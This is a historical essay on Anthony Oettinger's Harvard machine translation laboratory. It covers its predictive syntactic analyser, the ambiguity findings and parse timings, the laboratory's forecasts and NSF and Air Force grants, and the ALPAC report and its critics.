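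Converting a grammar to standard form may change the structures it gives to sentences. The laboratory's six rules for "The summer came." become four in standard form, because a single rule, S → article SP′ VP PD, replaces the first three. The new grammar accepts the same sentence but no longer shows directly that "the" and "summer" form a subject phrase. Kuno and Oettinger proposed adding labels to the rules so that the program could restore such phrases.

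These theorems show that if someone writes a context-free grammar of English or Russian, a predictive analyser can use it. They do not show that an adequate grammar of this kind exists, how many rules it would need, or whether its structures would match the way people understand sentences. Oettinger made a similar point in 1963 about a group of grammars that had turned out to be equivalent, saying there was no guarantee that any of them could be fitted satisfactorily to a natural language.

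Kuno and Oettinger thought standard-form grammars deserved study as possible models of how people speak and listen. They were "deeply impressed" by the simplicity of the corresponding machines, but wrote that this was no argument for the models without careful experiments.

### The size of the grammar

Bar-Hillel doubted that context-free grammars could work in practice. He argued that to be even tolerably accurate, they would need rules so numerous and complex "as to defeat the practical purpose of establishing these rules". Oettinger replied that the opposite had happened at Harvard, where the English grammar had shrunk from an initial 3,500 rules to 2,100 with some increase in power. He expected further refinements to bring it down to nearly 1,000.

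These figures make the reply look stronger than it is. Kuno and Oettinger attributed the removal of 900 rules to "droppable" predictions, which the program could fulfil or discard, so that one rule could replace two. If those 900 were part of the fall from 3,500 to 2,100, as seems likely, most of the reduction came from a more compact notation and did not show that English was simpler than Bar-Hillel feared.

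The grammar did not shrink as Oettinger had expected, either. According to *Syntactic Analysis of Natural Language* (1967), it then had several thousand rules, and Kuno estimated that refining it considerably would require about ten times as many.

### Ambiguity

More seriously, the analyser found too many structures. Oettinger reported in 1963 that the new programs had revealed "a far higher degree of legitimate syntactic ambiguity" in English and Russian than anyone had expected. He called the ambiguity "legitimate" because the languages allow the extra readings, even though people seldom notice them.

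The laboratory's favourite example came from F. W. Harwood of the University of Tasmania. It begins "People who apply for marriage licenses wearing shorts or pedal pushers" and ends "will be denied licenses". Pedal pushers are calf-length trousers, and the intended meaning is that applicants should dress properly. Kuno and Oettinger pointed out other readings:

- People who push pedals, like people who push dope, will be denied licences.
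- The rule applies to people who apply for something or who "pedal pushers", with "pedal" as a verb.
- The applicants want shorts, and the shorts are wearing marriage licences.

They also hinted at a second reading of the ending, presumably that the people will themselves be licenses that have been denied, just as "they" can be the planes in "they are flying planes". The analyser found several more readings.

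Scientific prose caused the same trouble. In one test sentence, slime formation is "dependent on" the "size of particles formed by mechanical means", the "amount of metal in the amalgam" and the "purity of solutions". The analyser produced five structures. In the correct one, slime formation depends on size, amount and purity. In another, the particles are formed by means, amount and purity. Both structures are equally grammatical and assign each word to the same class, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the subject. In the other three, "dependent" is a noun, on the pattern of "The fact is smoking kills".

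Kuno and Oettinger could remove some of the unwanted structures by changing the grammar, but this could also exclude good sentences. For example, the grammar did not allow a phrase to modify the first noun in a list, so it had no correct analysis for "I like wine imported from France, beer from Germany and sake from Japan". Adding the missing rules would have been easy, but the slime sentence would then have had another wrong structure, in which slime formation depends on the size of "particles, amount, and purity".

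Sherry had the same problem when using the program. In the 1962 discussion published as *Panel on Semantics and Syntactics* (Oettinger and Sager, 1963), Sherry said that a coarse grammar failed on many types of sentence, while a fine one produced many acceptable analyses that sometimes differed only slightly. Oettinger told the same panel that nobody knew how to formalise the choice among them.

No algorithm can determine for every context-free grammar whether the grammar gives some sentence more than one structure. Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved this, and Greibach showed that it holds even for a very restricted class of grammars.

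Proofs of this kind rely on a puzzle by the logician Emil Post. Given a list of pairs of strings, is there a sequence of pairs whose first members, joined together, spell the same thing as their second members? Post proved that no algorithm can answer this for every list. For any list, one can write a grammar that builds sentences from either the first members or the second members and appends the numbers of the pairs used. This grammar gives some sentence two structures exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm for detecting ambiguity would also solve Post's puzzle.

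This result means that grammar writers have no general test for ambiguity. Kuno and Oettinger concluded that they would have to look for special solutions by experiment. A program can still find all the structures of a particular sentence, as the Harvard analyser did, and one example is enough to show that a particular grammar is ambiguous.

### Parse counts and running times

Following every path was slow at first. Kuno and Oettinger made the 1963 program about five times as fast as the 1962 version by rewriting it, and droppable predictions made it another 2.5 times as fast. Even so, it took more than 40 minutes to analyse one 38-word sentence. A larger improvement followed, which Oettinger illustrated in 1965 with nine test sentences:

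| Structures found | Words | Minutes, 1963 version | Minutes, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | 25 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| 118 | 30 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| 94 | 38 | 42.4 | 0.2 |
| 71 | 20 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 31 | 23 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 18 | 32 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 35 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 29 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 27 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The total time fell from about 80 minutes to 1.5 minutes. The improved program recognised a well-formed part of a sentence the first time it occurred and did not analyse it again on other paths. Suppose a main clause has four possible structures and a subordinate clause has five. The sentence then has 4 × 5 = 20 structures, but 4 + 5 = 9 partial analyses are enough to describe them all. In the toy example, both pools contain only M after "flying", so the program would need to analyse "planes" only once. *The predictive analyzer and a path elimination technique* describes the method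 as efficient in both memory and time.

The number of structures did not depend simply on sentence length. The sentence with the most structures, 136, had 25 words, while one of 27 words had a single structure. Oettinger did not explain how the sentences were chosen, so they may not be typical of scientific writing.

The faster program still could not choose among the structures it found. Oettinger suggested that a person could help by ruling out some word classes beforehand. For "time flies like an arrow", for example, the dictionary has to list "time" as a noun, a modifier of another noun or a command, but a reader can immediately rule out the last two.

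Researchers also used the analyser for purposes other than translation. Sherry tried using it to measure how closely the words in a document were related. In "The man who was walking with the boy ate the apple", "boy" stands next to "ate", but the analysis connects "ate" directly to "man". In *Science* in 1964, R. A. Langevin and M. F. Owens published an analysis of the nuclear test ban treaty made with the Harvard program. *Machine Translation and Linguistics*, an appendix to the ALPAC report, cites their article as an accessible account of the ambiguities that computer analysis had revealed in ordinary sentences.

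## What the laboratory promised and what it was paid

Members of the laboratory were usually cautious in their forecasts of how well computers would translate, and more confident about what computers would reveal about language. Most of these forecasts appear in conference papers, a journal article and evidence to Congress, all addressed to outsiders. The laboratory's grant proposals would be a better guide to what it promised its sponsors.

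### Forecasts about translation

Giuliano and Oettinger made the most hopeful forecast in 1959. They hoped that the trial translator and the formula finder would eventually produce an "acceptably stable" set of translation rules, and that the trial translations would steadily improve in the meantime. They conceded that the search for rules "can never be quite finished", because natural languages are open systems. They also thought such a system should be suitable for mass-producing interim translations economically, but they set no date for any of this.

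In February 1960 Oettinger and Sherry stressed that they were not claiming a final solution to the problems of automatic translation. They said any such claim would be, "in mildest terms, premature".

Oettinger was blunter in evidence to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics the same year, when he said that "little that is both worthwhile and correct" could yet be said about meaning. He said that storing only one English word for each Russian word would already give smooth translations, but readers would trust the errors because the English was good. Bilingual editors could check the machine's work, but he thought they might be better employed translating "in the old-fashioned way".

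Others shared Harvard's caution. Yngve told the same committee that machines could not realistically reach 50% accuracy. Most witnesses found it very difficult to say when a working system would arrive, and the only optimistic estimate was 1961.

By 1963 Oettinger considered the outlook "grim" for anyone still hoping for fully automatic high-quality translation, Bar-Hillel's name for good translation with no human help. The problems of choosing the right English word and the right sentence structure remained unsolved. But he predicted that useful collaboration between people and machines would grow "in a gradual and unspectacular way". The fixation on full automation had prevented serious study of such collaboration.

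The change since 1959 is smaller than the word "grim" suggests. The hope that tested rules would gradually add up to full automation had faded, but the laboratory had not forecast it by any date, and its research plan had been cautious from the start.

Oettinger's regret in 1963 at having called dictionary output "translated" also had precedents. Giuliano and Oettinger had used the phrase "word-by-word translations" in 1959 but defined it as the simple substitution of words. In 1960 the Foundation, summarizing Harvard's results for Congress, described the output as "not true translations", because it took no account of grammar.

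Oettinger was judging systems built from hand-written dictionaries and grammars. Modern translation programs instead learn from very large collections of text, and people routinely use them to read foreign articles without a human editor.

### Forecasts about language

In 1960 the laboratory was much bolder about syntax. Oettinger and Sherry wrote that predictive analysis revealed an "unsuspected degree of simplicity, regularity, and universality" in sentence structure, though only "up to a certain point". Their evidence was the simplicity of the method. They could describe it without intricate flow charts and divide it into small routines that hardly depended on each other. Several people could therefore write the program together and add a routine without reworking the rest.

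This showed that the program was simple, but it did not show that Russian is. Neither the laboratory's 1963 English grammar nor the ambiguity it revealed was simple.

The theoretical forecasts did better. Oettinger had conjectured that the pushdown store had a natural role in analysing syntax and regarded the theorems of Chomsky and Evey as confirmation. Oettinger and Sherry had also expected their theory to help people design programming languages. The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), the ALPAC report, described programmers' "intense borrowing" from mathematical linguistics since about 1960. It added that programmers had independently discovered many of the methods for analysing syntax, so Harvard's share is uncertain.

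Oettinger was still optimistic about the study of language in 1963, partly because of the ambiguity findings. They raised "serious questions" about whether a computer could handle English or Russian without human help, either for translation or for finding information. But a program that displayed every ambiguity in a grammar allowed researchers to study the problem systematically, and Oettinger hoped this might eventually help explain how people usually settle on one interpretation of a sentence.

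### What the sponsors wanted

Burton Adkinson, head of the National Science Foundation's science information office, told the House committee in 1960 that the ultimate goal was to automate translation completely. He saw a "strong possibility" of one day reaching it, but said much more research was needed to find out whether it was possible and affordable. He did not believe that unedited output would be useful to research scientists, and had seen no convincing evidence that a machine with a human editor was better than an ordinary translator.

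The Foundation was thus more hopeful than Oettinger about full automation, and less hopeful about the rough output that Harvard was offering to specialists.

The CIA, by contrast, wanted a usable product early, even one "far short of a perfect translation". Its witness expected machines to translate between 3,000 and 50,000 words an hour, and to produce more than a human translator even if someone had to edit the results. The agency spent about $1.6 million on Georgetown's project, including money it passed through the Foundation.

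The Foundation, Harvard's main sponsor, was less interested in quick results than the CIA, so it was a better match for a laboratory that promised careful research and no early product.

### The grants

ALPAC listed eight grants to Harvard. The Foundation made all of them, and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center (RADC) contributed to four:

| Date | Foundation's own money | From RADC | Total |
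|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 1958 | $14,150 | $15,000 | $29,150 |
| 6 June 1958 | $26,200 | – | $26,200 |
| 23 September 1958 | $150,000 | $70,000 | $220,000 |
| 11 December 1959 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 29 December 1960 | $128,500 | $21,500 | $150,000 |
| 30 June 1962 | $160,160 | – | $160,160 |
| 29 June 1963 | $235,450 | – | $235,450 |
| 25 June 1964 | $240,500 | – | $240,500 |
| **Total** | **$1,054,960** | **$206,500** | **$1,261,460** |

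Harvard received 16% of the $6,585,227 that the Foundation listed as its own spending on machine translation. Only the University of Pennsylvania received more.

The first two grants together covered ten months, and the next two covered a year each. If the grant of December 1960 had to last until June 1962, the laboratory's income fell to about $100,000 a year, half its 1960 level.

The Air Force accounted for most of that fall. RADC provided half of the grant of December 1959, a seventh of the next one and nothing after that. This was not necessarily a judgement on Harvard, because the Air Force's total spending on machine translation fell from $1.5 million in fiscal 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. But RADC did not resume its payments to Harvard through the Foundation when that spending rose to more than $2 million in 1964. By then the Air Force was running its own translation service, which used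 the kind of photographic-memory system that Oettinger had criticised.

The laboratory received its two largest grants in 1963 and 1964, when Oettinger was calling the outlook for full automation grim. His frankness may not have hurt its funding, but this is hard to judge because ALPAC's list gives only the dates and amounts of the grants, not what they were for.

The laboratory worked mostly on syntax in 1963, and its known reports from 1965 onwards are on linguistic theory, so the grants probably paid for the study of language, about which Oettinger was optimistic. If so, they are weak evidence of how the Foundation would have treated a pessimistic proposal to build a translation system.

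The size of the grants was not unusual either. The Foundation gave MIT $225,000 in June 1962 and the University of California at Berkeley $249,000 in February 1963.

Georgetown, which had aimed at practical translation from the start, received no funding after 1963. Its ambitious promises may have been riskier than Harvard's cautious ones, but the difference in sponsors could explain the outcome equally well. Georgetown depended on a sponsor that wanted usable translations and could judge whether it was getting them, while Harvard's sponsor was paying for research.

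### Oettinger and ALPAC

In October 1963 Leland Haworth, the director of the National Science Foundation, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on automatic language processing to advise the Foundation, the Department of Defense and the CIA, which had been supporting the field for about a decade. The committee, known as ALPAC, first met in April 1964, with John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories as chairman. Oettinger and the psychologist John B. Carroll were its two members from Harvard. The Harvard Crimson reported that it would also study automatic abstracting and the indexing of foreign texts. Giuliano, who had moved to the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, appeared before the committee in December 1964.

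ALPAC defined machine translation as producing useful text with no human translation or editing. By this standard there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and none was "in immediate prospect". The committee cited a study in which people read physics texts translated from Russian. Readers of unedited machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

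The committee also saw no great need for machine translation. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while edited machine translation at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a Russian text and its English translation differ in length, but the gap is large.

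Several of these conclusions resemble Oettinger's in 1963. Oettinger had recommended training more bilingual specialists, and ALPAC pointed to studies in which scientists learned to read Russian in their own fields in 200 hours or less. Both favoured machine aids for human translators. However, Oettinger had treated the cost of typing as a major obstacle, and ALPAC's figures do not support this. Preparing the text for the computer accounted for only 11% of the Air Force's costs, while editing and putting together the final copy accounted for over 70%.

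#### The recommendations

ALPAC recommended spending in two areas. The first was computational linguistics, including automatic analysis of sentences and experiments in translation. The committee wanted the government to support this work as science, without judging it by "any immediate or foreseeable contribution to practical translation". The second was improving translation itself, for example by measuring its quality, reducing delays and comparing machine aids.

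The list included no explicit instruction to stop work on machine translation, but the committee had already written that researchers should press on "in the name of science", and that better practical translation was not a sensible motive. In July 1966 Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy committee that reviewed the report, described its advice as a "recommended reduction" in support for relatively short-term goals in translation.

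Brooks wrote because of a fear that the report, read on its own, might also end support for computational linguistics. To prevent this, Pierce had prepared a separate statement proposing four or five research centres, each costing $600,000 or $700,000 a year. The total of $2.5 to $3 million a year would preferably come from the Foundation. Each centre would have received at least two and a half times Harvard's largest grant.

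#### Parsing as evidence

The case for computational linguistics rested partly on results like Harvard's. According to ALPAC, most linguists in the mid-1950s thought that syntax was a matter of word order, word endings, function words such as prepositions, and intonation or punctuation, and that most ordinary sentences had only one syntactic structure. Programs like Harvard's multiple-path analyser had shown that these beliefs could not both be true, because many ordinary sentences would be ambiguous if syntax consisted only of those features. ALPAC's example was the test ban treaty study done with the Harvard program.

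ALPAC claimed that the recent "revolution in linguistics" would probably not have been extensive without attempts at machine translation and parsing. Its appendix on linguistics was more cautious, attributing the most dramatic changes to Chomsky and similar thinkers, whose work had little direct connection to computers.

Oettinger had a stake in this advice. The Foundation made its last listed grant to Harvard two months after ALPAC first met, and the committee later recommended that it support the kind of research Harvard was doing. This does not show that Oettinger wrote the passages on parsing. An early draft from May 1965, the National Academy of Sciences' *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing*, survives in Oettinger's copy. In the covering note, Pierce mentioned revising the draft to take account of text by David Hays of the RAND Corporation, another committee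 member with experience of machine translation.

The draft's recommendations were nearly the same as the final ones. The draft also defended the field's pioneers against an unnamed commentator who had called them "charlatans and crooks", but the published report omitted this sentence.

#### Was Oettinger still active?

Hutchins (1996) wrote in *ALPAC* that Oettinger and Hays had become disillusioned and were no longer active in machine translation research when the committee was meeting. Hutchins also wrote that Harvard's project ended in 1964.

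The grant of June 1964 makes this doubtful, since the Foundation counted it as support for machine translation. But each sponsor decided for itself what to include in ALPAC's list. The Foundation also included its grants to the University of Pennsylvania for work under the linguist Zellig Harris. According to Hutchins, even at the time people did not consider that work directly related to machine translation. The same could be true of the work funded by Harvard's last grant.

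Hutchins is therefore probably right if "machine translation research" means building a system to translate Russian. But Oettinger had not left the wider field, since the laboratory still had a large grant and continued to issue reports. "Disillusioned" is also too broad, because he had just expressed optimism about linguistics and machine aids.

### Criticisms of ALPAC

Hutchins accepted that machine translation in the 1960s was poor and did not appear to justify its cost, but he criticised how ALPAC had made its case.

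One complaint is that the committee considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian, and ignored business, industry and other languages. This limits how far its conclusions apply. In its defence, three government agencies had asked it for advice on their own spending.

Hutchins also thought it unfair to compare recent machine translations with the output of the Georgetown–IBM demonstration of 1954. The recent systems, none of them from Harvard and two still experimental, had to translate an unprepared article on space biology, while the 1954 program had handled only sentences chosen to suit it. ALPAC partly acknowledged this when it called the early results "deceptively encouraging" because the text was simple or selected, but it did not tell readers which of the newer systems were prototypes.

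The evidence on post-editing was weaker than the ALPAC report suggested. In the committee's own trial, eight translators found editing machine output harder than translating, eight found it easier and six found it about the same. The report's main text quoted at length a translator who had found post-editing as slow as translating from scratch.

Hutchins challenged the total cost as well. ALPAC stated that the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and closely related subjects over ten years. The total included $59,000 for ALPAC itself, $1,362,200 for the University of Pennsylvania and large military sums with no breakdown by recipient. Hutchins estimated that American research on machine translation had received closer to $12 to $13 million. Leaving out Pennsylvania would raise Harvard's share of the Foundation's spending from 16% to 20%.

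Harry Josselson, who led the machine translation group at Wayne State University, objected more generally to arguments from cost. In *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960*, Josselson (1971) argued that research and development is always expensive and that costs fall only once a system is in use, so it was premature to justify or dismiss machine translation "for financial reasons alone". He added that serious researchers had already given up full automation in favour of collaboration between people and machines.

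This is a reasonable warning against assuming that the costs of the 1960s were permanent, though Josselson had an interest in continued funding. It is less effective against ALPAC's other arguments. The Air Force's figures came from a service that operated daily, the committee saw no shortage of translators, and it recommended further study of machine-aided translation.

ALPAC's effect on research was also less sudden than its reputation suggests. Hutchins noted that the projects at the Universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, while the one at Wayne State continued until 1972 and the one at the University of Texas until 1975.
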